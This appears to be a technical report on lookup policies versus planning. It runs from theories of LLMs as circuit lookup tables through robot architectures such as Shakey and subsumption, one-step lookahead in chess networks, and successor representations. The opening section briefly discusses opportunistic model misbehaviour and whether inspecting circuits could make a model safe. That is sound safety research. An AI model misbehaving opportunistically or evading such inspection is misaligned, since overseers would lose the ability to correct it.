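Two proposals from 2026 apply the idea of lookup to language models. *The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs*, which concerns their behaviour, holds that a model succeeds at a task if and only if its training data contains sufficiently similar tasks. The rarity of a task should therefore predict failure better for models than for people. For example, a model should be much better at chess than at a version with slightly altered rules. The theory allows success at a rare task that splits into common ones, such as multiplying 132 by 832 and also naming the capital of Bolivia. This exception makes the theory hard to test, because almost any success at a new task could count as a combination of familiar parts unless someone specifies in advance which parts and combinations are familiar.

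The other proposal is that a language model is internally a giant lookup table whose entries are small circuits. This is meant to explain why language models have become very capable without behaving like the relentless optimizers that many AI safety researchers expected.

- Each circuit is shallow, because a forward pass has a limited number of serial steps.
- The circuits overlap in the same weights, so a network can hold far more of them than it has neurons. The proposal's author guesses at fewer than a quadrillion in a model with a trillion parameters.
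- The circuits are composable, meaning that one can use another's output, and they can correct some of each other's errors.
- A quick, highly parallel process chooses which circuits to use, without much step-by-step reasoning.

The author's evidence is mostly informal. Models working on a hard problem often seem to try one strategy after another, and less often use the details of a failure to design a better one. Their misbehaviour tends to look opportunistic rather than planned. If the account is right, enough training might let developers find and suppress a model's bad circuits, making it safe. The author admits that written reasoning complicates the account, since it lets a model chain many circuits together.

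One argument for the account is that a model must reduce the result of each forward pass to a single token, a word or word fragment that carries only about ten bits. Critics reply that much more information passes between positions through attention, the mechanism that lets a transformer draw on earlier positions. A later position can use internal results that never appeared as words. In GPT-3, each position has 12,288 numbers at each of 96 layers, or more than a million in total. But information taken from one layer can only feed into later layers, so whatever the network works out in its final layer can reach the next forward pass only through the chosen token.

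A second objection is that shallow parts can form deep computations. A single logic gate is as shallow as a circuit can be, but enough gates can run any program that fits in the computer's memory. Blockhead's 152 gates solve long problems because the program reuses them and tracks its progress with markers. A language model that writes out its reasoning can reuse its circuits in a similar way, with the text as its memory. Checking circuits individually would therefore not be enough to make the model safe, since a circuit that adds numbers or recalls a fact is neither safe nor unsafe by itself. Checking combinations would be much harder, because a quadrillion circuits could form around 10^30 pairs.

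*Against LLM reductionism* (2023) also objects to calling language models "just" lookup tables, because experiments suggest that these models can learn general algorithms and represent the world in ways similar to people. The 2026 account is compatible with this if some of the circuits it describes are general algorithms. But a table that contains algorithms is not necessarily a lookup policy, because the model may choose a circuit by lookup and that circuit may then predict and compare the results of several actions.

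## Reactive, deliberative and hybrid robots

A robot has little time for computation when it must stop before hitting a wall, but it may also have to complete tasks with many steps. Since the 1960s, engineers have built control systems to try to meet both demands, including several forms between a lookup policy and a planner. They also documented which parts were useful alone and which needed the rest of the system.

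### Shakey and STRIPS

SRI, a research institute in California, developed the mobile robot Shakey between 1966 and 1972. It was a motorised vehicle with a television camera, a range-finder and touch sensors, and a large computer controlled it by radio. In *Shakey the Robot*, Nilsson (1984) compares the robot's built-in skills, such as pushing a box or going to a doorway, to animal instincts.

Shakey is the standard example of the sense-plan-act approach. Sensors update a model of the world, a planner uses the model to find a sequence of actions, and the robot carries them out. *Research and Applications Artificial Intelligence*, by Raphael, Duda and colleagues, lists the 1971 version's model, which contains 170 statements in formal logic recording facts such as which room each box is in and which doorways are clear.

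The STRIPS planner represented each skill by an operator with three parts: the skill's preconditions, the statements it makes false and the statements it makes true. *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* (Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, 1972) gives the example of a robot in room 1 that has to fetch a box from room 2.

1. The goal is to have a box in room 1. The model has no box there, so STRIPS looks for an operator that would put one there, and finds "push the box through the door".
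2. Pushing requires the robot to be in the same room as the box, so this becomes a subgoal.
3. "Go through the door" would achieve the subgoal, and its preconditions already hold.
4. STRIPS updates the model as if the robot had gone through the door. Pushing is now possible, and a second update puts the box in room 1.

Usually several operators look relevant at some step, so STRIPS has to explore a tree of possibilities. On the computer of the time, it took about 3 minutes to produce a four-step plan and 14 minutes for a seven-step one. It failed on a problem that needed 11 steps.

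Fikes and colleagues reduced the search by storing old plans, with variables in place of the particular rooms and boxes. STRIPS could then use all or part of a stored plan as a single operator. This cut the time for the seven-step problem to under 5 minutes and the search tree from 51 nodes to 9. STRIPS still searched, unlike a lookup policy, but the stored plans also let it find the 11-step plan, in about 9 minutes.

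Another program, PLANEX, supervised the robot as it carried out the plan. After each action, PLANEX looked for the latest point in the plan from which the remaining steps would still work. This let it skip steps that had become unnecessary and repeat steps that had failed. If no part of the plan applied, it called STRIPS again. In one experiment, a box blocked the door to the target room, and PLANEX sent the robot through a different room.

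*On Three-Layer Architectures* (Gat, 1998) describes information in a sense-plan-act system as flowing only one way, from sensors to model to plan to motors. This doesn't quite fit Shakey, because PLANEX did check results. Gat's other criticisms, which apply more widely, are that the world can change during the minutes a robot spends planning, and that one failed step can leave the robot carrying out the later steps in the wrong place. Researchers sometimes had to chase a robot to press its emergency stop.

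Shakey avoided much of this trouble because its surroundings were simple. The boxes had plain red, grey or white surfaces, the floor had no visible markings, and even lighting nearly eliminated shadows. In Shakey's model, unknown objects could turn up in only one of the seven rooms.

### Subsumption

A sense-plan-act robot needs some version of every part before it can do anything. In *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot*, Brooks (1986) proposed dividing the control system by behaviour instead, so that a single layer would make a working robot. He called this a subsumption architecture. He described eight levels of competence, the highest of which involved reasoning about how objects behave. He had built the lowest two and part of the third.

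- Level 0 avoids collisions. It treats each obstacle as a repulsive force proportional to 1/d², where d is the distance, so an obstacle half a metre away pushes four times as hard as one a metre away. One module adds up the forces, and another turns the robot away if the total is large. A separate module halts the robot if something is directly ahead.
- Level 1 makes the robot wander. It picks a new heading every ten seconds or so and combines it with the total force from level 0, which steers the robot around obstacles.
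- Level 2 explores. When the robot has been idle for a few seconds, this layer stops the wandering and looks for a corridor of free space. It then sends headings to level 1 until the robot has travelled far enough.

The modules are small machines with a few internal states that exchange messages over wires. A higher layer controls a lower one by connecting an extra wire to it. A message on this wire can suppress a module's normal input, replacing it for a set time, or inhibit the module's output, blocking it without replacing it. For example, when level 1 has a heading to follow, its steering command suppresses the level 0 command to run away. If level 1 stops sending commands, the level 0 command gets through again.

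Brooks debugged each layer thoroughly before adding the next, and did not change it afterwards. Level 1 could make the robot wander safely only because level 0 already kept it from hitting nearby obstacles. The robot could also fall back on the lower layers when a higher layer produced no result in time.

With level 0 alone, the robot moved to an open space and stayed there until something approached, and two people could herd it through doorways. With level 1 added, it set off in a random direction after a few seconds. With level 2 added, it usually headed for the most distant point in the room, and got there even when people walked in front of it. Sometimes a sonar error gave it a target behind a wall, and it stopped where the pull of the target roughly balanced the push of the wall. After a few idle seconds, level 2 started a new scan. The robot could remember a target and track its own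 progress towards it, but it never compared routes.

This history resembles the path that gradient descent needs, because each addition was useful as soon as it was in place. However, Brooks froze his finished layers, while gradient descent normally adjusts all of a network's weights together. Freezing is practical only if the layers are fairly independent, but Ralph Hartley and Frank Pipitone, whom Gat quotes, found that higher layers interfered with the internal workings of lower ones. Even a small change at the bottom could therefore mean redesigning the whole controller.

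Subsumption also seemed to reach a limit. Its most capable robot, Herbert, searched offices for soda cans and retrieved them, but Gat knew of no record of it completing the whole task flawlessly. Two later robots, Tooth and Rocky III, were much more reliable at a simpler collecting task. Their higher layers gave the lower ones input or advice instead of overriding their results. But changing either robot's task required rewriting its program.

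### Does intelligent behaviour need planning?

In his 1991 article "Intelligence without Representation", Brooks suggested that perception and movement were the harder part of intelligence, because evolution took far longer to produce them than reasoning. He also argued that a robot that keeps checking the world with its sensors has little need for a detailed internal model. According to *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective*, he later said he accepted partial models of the world but rejected explicit representations of goals inside the machine. A robot built on that principle could be very capable, but unlike retargetable search, it could not accept a new goal as an input.

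Kirsh (1991), in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man*, read Brooks as claiming that about 97% of human activity needs no concepts, and agreed that reactions go further than most AI researchers thought. In a jigsaw puzzle, for example, a player can tell whether a piece fits by looking at it and the gap. A correct placement never makes a later one impossible, so thinking ahead doesn't help. Reactions are enough when the senses supply the cues for a good choice and no available choice does lasting harm.

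Kirsh argued that much of human life does not meet these conditions. His examples include predicting what other people will do, taking precautions against dangers still out of sight, and following advice not phrased from one's own point of view. Even making tea for guests requires some planning, because the number of guests determines how much water to boil and how many cups have to fit on the tray. Recovering from failure can also require understanding. When the usual repairs don't fix a radio, a repairer has to work out what is wrong, and the same symptom may need different repairs in different radios.

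Brooks's practical reply was that recalling and reasoning about organised knowledge takes too long for most actions. Kirsh pointed out that people choose among dozens of words within a fraction of a second when they speak, so using concepts need not be slow. This weakens Brooks's case against concepts more than his case against search, because choosing a word quickly may involve a lot of stored knowledge but little comparison of future consequences. Kirsh's reply is strongest on tasks like packing the tray, where an early choice restricts later ones and nothing in view shows which choice is best. A training process would benefit somewhat from lookahead on such tasks, but not on jigsaw puzzles.

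### Choosing among stored procedures

Several systems from the late 1980s kept the speed of reactions but handled longer tasks. Philip Agre and David Chapman's Pengi (1987) played a video game in which a penguin kicks blocks of ice at bees. Like Chapman's later block-stacking program, Pengi had a circuit of stored reactions and a visual system that tracked a few things at a time. The visual system identified each thing by its role, such as "the bee that is chasing me", so one reaction worked for any bee. The circuit controlled what the visual system looked for and used the simple facts it returned to choose a move. Pengi made no plan, but it could look along a block's path to see whether a kick would hit a bee.

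Each of James Firby's reactive action packages (RAPs) stores several methods for a task, the conditions under which each method applies, and a test for whether the task is done. The system picks a method that suits the current situation, tries it, and picks again if the test shows that the task isn't done. A package for opening a door might include turning the handle, pushing a button and asking for help. Programmers write the methods in advance, and the system decides only which to use and when.

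The procedural reasoning system (PRS), which Michael Georgeff and Amy Lansky described in 1987, also has a library of procedures. It records its current beliefs, its goals and the procedures it has started. A step in a procedure can be a goal, and PRS chooses a procedure for that goal only when it reaches the step. New information can also trigger a more urgent procedure. PRS can therefore carry out a long and flexible course of action without first predicting its outcome.

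In this report's terms, both systems are closer to lookup policies with memory than to planners, though they can look like planners from outside. Stored conditions select each procedure, and neither system simulates the outcomes of the alternatives.

### Three layers

Around 1990, at least three groups independently developed an architecture that combined fast reactions, stored procedures and a planner. Gat, who led one of the groups, distinguished the layers by the information they store. The controller runs simple skills, such as following a wall, and stores almost nothing. The sequencer chooses which skill to run and keeps a record of what has happened so far. The deliberator makes predictions about the future and handles any slow computation, such as searching for a route.

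The controller must finish each cycle within a short, fixed time. Its skills must also detect their own failures so that the sequencer can try something else. Gat did not want to use a universal plan as the sequencer because a robot often doesn't know exactly what state it is in, and such a plan ignores what the robot has already tried. Brains also have to combine fast habits with slower planning.

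In 3T, the version developed by Peter Bonasso's group, the planner gives the sequencer a plan to carry out. In Gat's version, ATLANTIS, the sequencer controls the system and sends the planner specific queries.

| System | Stored in advance | Planned for the current task | What passes between the parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shakey | skills, their preconditions and effects, old plans | the full sequence of skills | a plan to the supervisor, which calls the skills |
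| Subsumption | layers of reactions | at most a heading and a distance | messages that replace or block others |
| Pengi | reactions and visual operations | nothing | requests to the visual system, facts in return |
| RAPs | several methods for each task | nothing, unless a planner is added | commands to skills, results in return |
| PRS | procedures with goals and conditions | nothing beyond the choice of procedure | beliefs, goals and subgoals |
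| 3T | skills, RAPs and a planner | a sequence of tasks | a plan downwards, results upwards |
| ATLANTIS | skills, a sequencing program and a planner | whatever the sequencer asks for | questions to the planner, answers in return |

Gat's robot Alfred shows what each layer contributed. In the first of its two events at a 1993 robot contest, it had to escape from a furnished office and cross an area full of boxes. It tried three possible door positions in turn, avoiding obstacles on the way, and came second without any planning. In the second event, it had to find a coffee pot in a maze and deliver it. Alfred had a map but not its starting position. It followed the walls and recorded each turn until the deliberator could match the sequence to only one place on the map. The deliberator then planned its routes. Alfred was the only robot to complete this event, although someone had to tell it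 when it was near the pot because it had no sensor to detect it.

Both of the deliberator's algorithms were simple exhaustive searches, which Gat called "trivial and uninteresting". They could be simple because the maze was small and the lower layers handled movement through it. The planner depended on the map, the record of turns, and the wall-following and obstacle avoidance, which would have been useful even without a planner.

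Alfred is therefore some evidence that earlier layers can make search easier to add. It is much weaker evidence that search itself can develop gradually, because a person wrote the search algorithms whole and connected them to the rest. The same is true of Shakey and 3T. Gradient descent would first have to find a useful fragment of a planner, and these robots never had to run with only part of one.

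### Robots with a slow and a fast network

Robots from 2025 and 2026 often divide the work between two trained networks, one slow and one fast. The slow one is usually a vision-language model, which can interpret instructions and scenes because it was trained on large amounts of text and images. The fast one is a control policy that turns camera images and joint positions into movements.

The humanoid robot company Figure introduced such a system, Helix, in February 2025. Its slow network has 7 billion parameters and runs 7 to 9 times a second, while its fast network has 80 million and runs 200 times a second. The fast network acts more than 20 times for each update from the slow one. In January 2026, Figure added a third network for balance and whole-body movement, which runs 1,000 times a second. Nvidia's GR00T N1, from March 2025, runs its vision-language model 10 times a second and produces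 movements 120 times a second.

In Nvidia's tests on a real humanoid robot, GR00T N1 succeeded on 76.8% of attempts, compared with 46.4% for Diffusion Policy, a widely used method for training control policies. With a tenth of the training demonstrations, the success rates were 42.6% and 10.2%. These gains can't be credited to the two-part design alone, because GR00T N1 had also learned from a lot of other data.

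Hi Robot, which the company Physical Intelligence presented in February 2025, is a closer test of the division between slow and fast models. Its slow model runs about once a second and gives the fast policy a short written instruction, such as to pick up a particular object. The combination followed complex requests better than a single policy trained on the same data. It also followed instructions over 40% more accurately than a version that used the general-purpose model GPT-4o as the slow model, so the benefit depended on training the slow model for the job.

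Developers didn't have to write a search algorithm for these robots, but they did start with a slow network that was already capable and attach it to a fast controller. In Helix, the two were then trained together, and errors in the robot's movements were used to adjust both. The slow network passes the controller a list of numbers whose meaning nobody specified. These numbers could encode several future steps, or only what to reach for now.

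## One-step lookahead

One-step lookahead is the simplest way to act on an environment model's predictions. If s′ is the predicted next state and V is the agent's evaluator, the rule is:

chosen action = the a that maximises R(s,a) + γV(s′)

Bellman's equation contains the same sum, with the true values in place of the agent's evaluator. If the evaluator is exactly right, one step is enough for perfect play, because the true value of a state already reflects everything that can follow from it. In chess, the opponent moves next, so the agent picks the move that leaves the opponent with the lowest score.

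### Is comparing scores lookahead?

Two other procedures also score every action and choose the highest-scoring one, but without having to predict the next state, s′. One compares stored action values, Q(s,a), and the other compares a policy network's outputs.

A correct action value equals R(s,a) + γV(s′), so it is the saved result of a one-step lookahead. The two methods choose the same action until the environment changes. Suppose someone swaps the rooms in the two-door maze, so that door A now leads to room B, and tells the agent. An agent with lookahead and accurate room values only has to update its environment model, and then it takes door B to room A and collects 10. An agent with action values still has 10 stored for door A, so it takes door A and gets at most 7.

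One-step lookahead doesn't help with changes more than one step away. If the reward at exit D disappears instead, the lookahead agent still scores room A at 10 and goes in, even if its model includes the change. The agent has to be inside the room before its predictions show that neither exit has a reward.

Choosing the action with a policy network's highest output is still a lookup policy, and choosing the action with the highest predicted value relies on a stored prediction. However, the second method would be lookahead if the network, given a state and an action, worked out the next state internally before scoring it.

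*Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) uses "searchless" for both chess networks that choose a move in a single pass and players that score the position after every legal move. But by the definition above, the second group uses one-step lookahead.

### Why one step helps

Real evaluators are imperfect, but one-step lookahead can still improve on the policy they describe. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) credits this result, the policy improvement theorem, to Howard in 1960. Suppose V gives the true values of some policy π, however poor. Let W give the values of a new policy that looks one step ahead with V in every state. Then

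W(s) ≥ V(s) for every state s

and the new policy is strictly better in at least one state unless π was already optimal.

The proof is short in a deterministic environment. Let the new policy start at state s and, at each step i = 1, 2, …, collect reward rᵢ and move to state sᵢ.

1. V(s) is the reward for π's own action plus the discounted value of the state it leads to. The new policy picks the action with the largest such sum, so V(s) ≤ r₁ + γV(s₁).
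2. The same holds at the next state: V(s₁) ≤ r₂ + γV(s₂). Substituting this into the first line gives V(s) ≤ r₁ + γr₂ + γ²V(s₂).
3. Repeating the substitution adds one more of the new policy's rewards each time. The leftover term, γⁿV(sₙ), vanishes if γ is below 1 or the run ends. The rest is the new policy's full return, so V(s) ≤ W(s).

If the two policies have equal values everywhere, V satisfies Bellman's equation and π was already optimal.

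In the maze, one-step lookahead using the coin-tossing agent's poor values, 5 for room A and 4.5 for room B, picks door A and then exit D, and collects 10. The improvement can be larger in bigger environments. On a four-by-four grid with exits at two opposite corners, a random walker takes 14 to 22 steps on average to get out, depending on where it starts. An agent that looks one step ahead using the random walker's values needs at most three. Those values greatly overstate the distance to an exit, but the neighbouring square with the best value is still always closer to one.

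Policy iteration repeats this process, computing new values for each improved policy. According to the survey, it typically finds the best policy in 5 to 10 rounds. *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains the large gains by relating them to Newton's method, which solves an equation by repeatedly replacing a curve with its tangent line and solving for the line. One-step lookahead amounts to one round of Newton's method on Bellman's equation, starting from the trained evaluator.

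One-step lookahead can improve even programs that already search. *Superior Computer Chess with Model Predictive Control, Reinforcement Learning, and Rollout* (2024) adds a layer of one-move lookahead on top of existing chess engines. For each possible move, one engine predicts the opponent's reply and another evaluates the resulting position. This improved both weak engines and top ones such as Stockfish.

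### When the evaluator is wrong

With the maze's rough evaluator, one-step lookahead fails:

- door A: 0 + 4 = 4
- door B: 0 + 6 = 6

The agent takes door B. Inside, it compares the actual rewards at the exits, chooses E and gets 7. An agent following the trained habit gets 10 without comparing anything.

This is consistent with the theorem, whose guarantee is only relative to the policy that the evaluator describes. Scores of 4 and 6 happen to be the true values of a policy that chooses exit D 40% of the time in room A and exit E 80% of the time in room B. That policy averages at most 6 from the start, and lookahead raises this to 7. The agent's habit was better than that policy, so the guarantee did not cover it. A network with good habits and a rough evaluator would therefore increase its loss by switching to lookahead too early.

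A learned evaluator's scores often don't match the values of any policy. For example, a score of 12 for room B is more than any policy could earn there. In such cases the theorem gives no guarantee, and lookahead can make the agent's choices worse. A longer horizon can limit the harm from evaluator errors, and looking two steps ahead would remove it in this maze.

More experience doesn't always correct the mistake either. If the agent updates scores only for the rooms it visits, it keeps taking door B, and its score for B rises towards 7 while its score for A stays at 4. To correct the score for A, it has to try door A now and then, or use its environment model to recalculate the value of room A.

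### Three targets for one kind of network

Chess allows a more controlled comparison, because researchers can train similar networks to predict moves or values. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) used Stockfish 16 to annotate 10 million human games from Lichess. For each of about 530 million positions, Stockfish estimated the chance of winning from the position itself and after every legal move. The estimates for legal moves produced 15.3 billion action values. Computing these at 50 milliseconds each took the equivalent of 8,864 days on one machine.

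Ruoss and colleagues trained transformers on three targets:

- Best move: the network predicts Stockfish's top choice, and the player makes the legal move with the highest probability. This is a lookup policy.
- State value: the network predicts the chance of winning from a position. The player scores the position after each legal move and picks the one that is worst for the opponent, which is one-step lookahead.
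- Action value: the network receives a position and a move, and predicts the chance of winning after that move. The player runs it for every legal move and picks the highest score.

The table compares networks with 9 million parameters. Elo ratings measure playing strength from game results, and a player rated 100 points higher can expect to score about 64%. The ratings here are relative to the best-move network.

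| Training target | Puzzles solved, same games | Elo, same games | Elo, same number of examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action value | 83.3% | +492 | +252 |
| State value | 77.5% | +257 | +264 |
| Best move | 65.7% | 0 | 0 |

When trained on the same games, the action-value network performed clearly better than the state-value network. But it had about 30 times as many training examples, because a position has about 30 legal moves. When each network learned from 40 million examples, the two performed equally well within the margin of error. An exact prediction of the next position therefore gave no measurable advantage over scoring the move directly. This may be because a chess move changes only a few squares, so a network can easily work out the immediate result.

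The best-move network remained about 250 points behind, so it would score under 20% against either of the others. This gap is weaker evidence for lookahead than its size suggests. Ruoss and colleagues attribute it mainly to the training labels, since a best-move label doesn't show how good the other moves are. They suspect that training on Stockfish's full distribution over moves would largely close the gap. The two value-based players also run their networks once for every legal move, rather than once per position as the best-move player does.

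### One network, used three ways

The networks of AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program based on AlphaZero's design, each have a policy output and a value output. The same weights can therefore play by the policy alone, by one-step lookahead with the value output, or by tree search with both. Ruoss and colleagues tested all three. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) later tested the first two with other Leela networks, an older convolutional one and a transformer called Leela-CF. They set Ruoss's largest network at 2299, its rating in the earlier tournament, to align the two rating scales.

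| Network | Policy alone | One-step lookahead | Search with 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela (T82) | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |
| Leela (older convolutional) | 2096 | 2168 | not tested |
| Leela-CF | 2374 | 2466 | not tested |

One step of lookahead added between 72 and 215 points, and search added another 478 for AlphaZero and 440 for Leela. Leela Chess Zero's *How well do Lc0 networks compare to the greatest transformer network* (2024) reports that value typically outperforms policy by about 150 points on puzzles. Some of this advantage may come from the outputs themselves rather than from lookahead, because Leela's policy output learns to imitate the choices of a search, while its value output learns to predict who wins.

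The one-step players were also slow, because they ran the network on each resulting position separately. Leela took 117 milliseconds per move with one-step lookahead and 116 with the full search, which was 440 points stronger. With the policy alone, it took about 4 milliseconds.

Leela's policy alone was rated 300 points higher than AlphaZero with one-step lookahead. This suggests that prior training affects how well an agent plays more than a single step of lookahead does, although *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* ranks lookahead as the more important of the two.

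### What the move generator supplies

In all these tests, ordinary code outside the network lists the legal moves, runs the network for each one and compares the scores, so training only has to produce the evaluator. When the network estimates state values, the code also computes the position after each move, which makes it a perfect one-step model of the environment.

Ruoss and colleagues tested their networks without the list of legal moves. The best-move network chose a legal move at least 99.5% of the time. The action-value network did so in at most 10.5% of positions on any test set, because training never adjusted its scores for illegal moves. So a network can learn the rules, but it may not if outside code always applies them.

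Outside code also compensated for two weaknesses when the networks played on Lichess. A game is drawn if the same position occurs three times, but the networks received only the current position, so a program checked for repetitions. The second weakness was that a network with several winning plans could switch between them at random and fail to finish the game, because the training data gave every forced win a score of 100%, whether it took three moves or five. Discounting would have favoured the quicker win, but Ruoss and colleagues instead let Stockfish choose the move when the top five moves all scored above 99%.

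Even with a perfect move generator, one-step lookahead plays worse in positions unlike those its evaluator was trained on. The 9-million-parameter network's rating against other programs fell from 2054 in standard chess to 1539 in Fischer random chess, which shuffles the starting positions of the pieces.

These ratings measure how much a trained evaluator gains from a ready-made one-step search. They are not evidence that a network would learn the rest of the procedure through training, although Miłosz and colleagues cite signs of learned look-ahead in one of Leela's networks.

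### Searchless chess since 2024

Better networks have since reduced the need for one-step lookahead. Leela-CF's policy, rated 2374, is stronger than Ruoss's largest network, rated 2299, and uses less than 2% as much computation per move. *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* (2025) instead moves the lookahead into the network, training a model to plan ahead without an external search program.

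Miłosz and colleagues tried to improve Leela-CF's policy by letting it play against itself without search, but their best version gained only about 17 rating points. The original network finds a forced mate in one move 99.9% of the time, but a forced mate in five only 58% of the time. A version they trained only on puzzles solved 96.8% of a large puzzle set, compared with 93.9% for the original. Its rating was 258 points lower, however, so puzzle scores are a poor substitute for results in games.

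Calling these networks grandmaster-level also requires some caution. Ruoss's largest network was rated 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, almost 600 points above its rating against other programs. Miłosz and colleagues avoid the term, partly because nobody has tested such networks at classical time controls. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports that Leela's policy won all five games against a human player rated above 2100, well below grandmaster strength.

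Ratings also depend on the programs used as opponents. *CHSM8* (2026) measured Ruoss's three networks against Stockfish and rated the smallest at 2403, the middle one at 2584 and the largest at 2505. It also tested ChessLFM, a network that can play with or without its own three-step search. The search raised ChessLFM's rating from 1687 to 2001 but took about 30 times as long per move. In direct play, two of the CHSM8 networks used only one forward pass per move and were still 50 to 70 points stronger than ChessLFM with search.

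## Stored predictions: successor representations and goal-conditioned values

Stored action values go out of date when a reward changes, because each value combines where an action leads with how much reward there is along the way. *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning* (Dayan, 1993) proposed a successor representation, which stores only which states the agent can expect to visit and how soon. The agent combines these predictions with the current rewards to get a value.

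### Predicting visits

Take an agent with a fixed policy. Let T(s,s′) be the probability that its next step from s leads to s′, and let w list the reward in each state. *Reward Bases* derives the successor representation by writing the values of all states as a series:

V = w + γTw + γ²T²w + … = (I + γT + γ²T² + …)w

The terms are the reward now, the expected reward after one step, after two steps, and so on. I is the identity matrix, which leaves w unchanged. The sum in brackets is the successor representation, M. Just as 1 + x + x² + … equals 1/(1 − x) for small x, the sum equals an inverse:

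M = (I − γT)⁻¹ and V = Mw

Each entry M(s,j) is the expected number of visits to state j from state s, with later visits discounted. In the two-door maze with γ = 0.9, an agent following its trained habit starts at S, reaches room A after one step and reaches exit D after two. The row for S contains 1 for S, 0.9 for A, 0.81 for D and 0 for everything else. With a reward of 10 at D, S is worth 8.1. If the reward doubles, the same row immediately gives 16.2. The values of all other states also update immediately, because they use the same w.

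The agent can learn M without knowing T, by temporal-difference learning, which moves each prediction towards the one that follows it. After a step from s to s′, the agent adjusts every entry in the row for s:

M(s,j) ← M(s,j) + α[1(s = j) + γM(s′,j) − M(s,j)]

Here α is the learning rate, and 1(s = j) is 1 if j is the state the agent has just left and 0 otherwise. Suppose α = 0.5, γ = 1, and each state's row starts with 1 for the state itself and 0 for every other state. After one run from S through A to D, the entry for D is 0.5 in A's row but still 0 in S's row. The agent updates S's row only when it walks from S to A, so that row's entry for D rises to 0.25 on the second run and 0.5 on the third.

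Model-free agents learn ordinary values by the same kind of rule. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* argues that choices that look model-based could therefore come from much the same mechanisms as habits, applied to a different input. The predictions take more memory, though, since a maze with 100 squares has 100 state values but 10,000 entries in M.

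Dayan was originally interested in generalisation. Two states should have similar representations if similar states follow them, so that what is learned about one carries over to the other. Two squares on opposite sides of a long wall are close together in space but have different successors, so their representations should differ.

### What one habit leaves out

The successor representation depends on the policy the agent followed while learning it. Under the trained habit in the maze, it predicts one visit to D from door A, one visit to E from door B, and no visits to C or F from either door. The table, again with γ = 1, shows what happens when the maze changes.

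| Change | Score for door A | Score for door B | Agent gets | Search gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 7 | 10 | 10 |
| D falls to 0 | 0 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| D falls to 0, C rises to 12 | 0 | 7 | 7 | 12 |
| Rooms A and B swap exits | 10 | 7 | 7 | 10 |
| The goal is now to reach F | 0 | 0 | no basis for choosing | reaches F |

When D loses its reward, the agent correctly switches to door B, which it would not do if it relied on the trained habit or stored action values. When the reward at C also rises to 12, even if the agent has learned about the new reward, it multiplies the 12 by a prediction of zero visits to C.

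In the fourth row, what lies beyond room A is swapped with what lies beyond room B. The agent learns this from runs that begin inside the rooms. Its predictions for the rooms change, but its predictions for the doors don't, because these runs never pass through them. It therefore takes door A and finds that the best exit there is now E.

Storing predictions for a different policy would avoid some of these errors. If the agent had learned them while choosing by coin toss in each room, it would predict half a visit each to C and D after door A, and half a visit each to E and F after door B. It would then choose correctly in every row except the fourth. But averaging also causes errors. If F rose from 2 to 4 in the original maze, door B would score 5.5 and door A 5, so the agent would choose door B and miss the 10 at D.

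### Features and several policies

In large environments, an agent can predict features of its future instead of visits to individual states. A delivery robot might predict how many parcels it will deliver and how much energy it will use. If φₜ lists the features at step t, the successor features of an action are their expected discounted sum, and multiplying this by the reward weights gives the action value:

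ψ(s,a) = E[φ₁ + γφ₂ + γ²φ₃ + …]

Q(s,a) = ψ(s,a)·w

Suppose one route delivers 3 parcels for 20 units of energy and another delivers 2 parcels for 5 units. If a parcel is worth 10 and a unit of energy costs 1, the routes score 10 and 15. If the cost of energy falls to 0.2, they score 26 and 19, and the robot switches to the first route without learning anything new about either.

*Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2016) combines successor features with generalised policy improvement, in which the agent stores predictions for several policies. For each action, it takes the highest score that any of these policies gives:

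chosen action = the a that maximises the largest ψᵢ(s,a)·w over all stored policies i

This extends the policy improvement theorem from one policy to many. If the stored predictions are exact, the agent does at least as well as it would by following any one of the policies. In the maze, adding a second policy that takes exits C and F is enough for the agent to find the 12 at C or reach F. In larger environments, the method can undervalue a route that starts like one stored policy and continues like another, because each prediction assumes the agent follows a single policy throughout.

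Successor features give exact values only for rewards that are weighted sums of the chosen features. For example, a robot whose features don't include noise can't respond to a new penalty for making it. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018) later proved weaker performance guarantees for other rewards.

### Goals as inputs

A goal-conditioned value function, Q(s,a,g), takes the goal g as an input. It estimates how well the agent can reach g if it takes action a in state s and then acts as well as possible for that goal. At S, it would score door B above door A for goal F, even if the agent usually avoided F. Training can provide many goals with little extra work by treating states the agent happened to reach as if they had been its goals.

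The values for separate goals can't simply be added together, because each assumes different behaviour. An agent in the middle of a corridor may be able to reach either end within ten steps, but not both. To weigh several rewards against each other, it needs a prediction for one policy that takes all of them into account.

Forward-backward representations, which Touati and Ollivier introduced in 2021, store a whole family of policies and their predictions. During training, the agent sees no rewards. It learns a backward network B, which turns each state into a list of d numbers, and a forward network F, whose inputs are a state, an action and a task code z. As Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues (2025) explain in *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models*, the two networks fit together as follows:

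- Multiplying F(s,a,z) by B(s′) gives the expected discounted visits to s′ under the policy for z, relative to how common s′ is in the training data.
- The policy for z takes the action that maximises F(s,a,z)·z.
- To set a new reward function r, the agent averages r(s)B(s) over sampled states and uses the result as z.
- To reach a single state g, it uses z = B(g).

In the maze, B could give each exit its own position in the list, so that z would list the exits' rewards, up to scale. With a reward of 12 at C and 0 at D, F would predict that door A leads to C, because the best policy for those rewards goes there. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that without this link between policies and rewards, the agent may need a lot of computation to search its stored policies for a suitable one.

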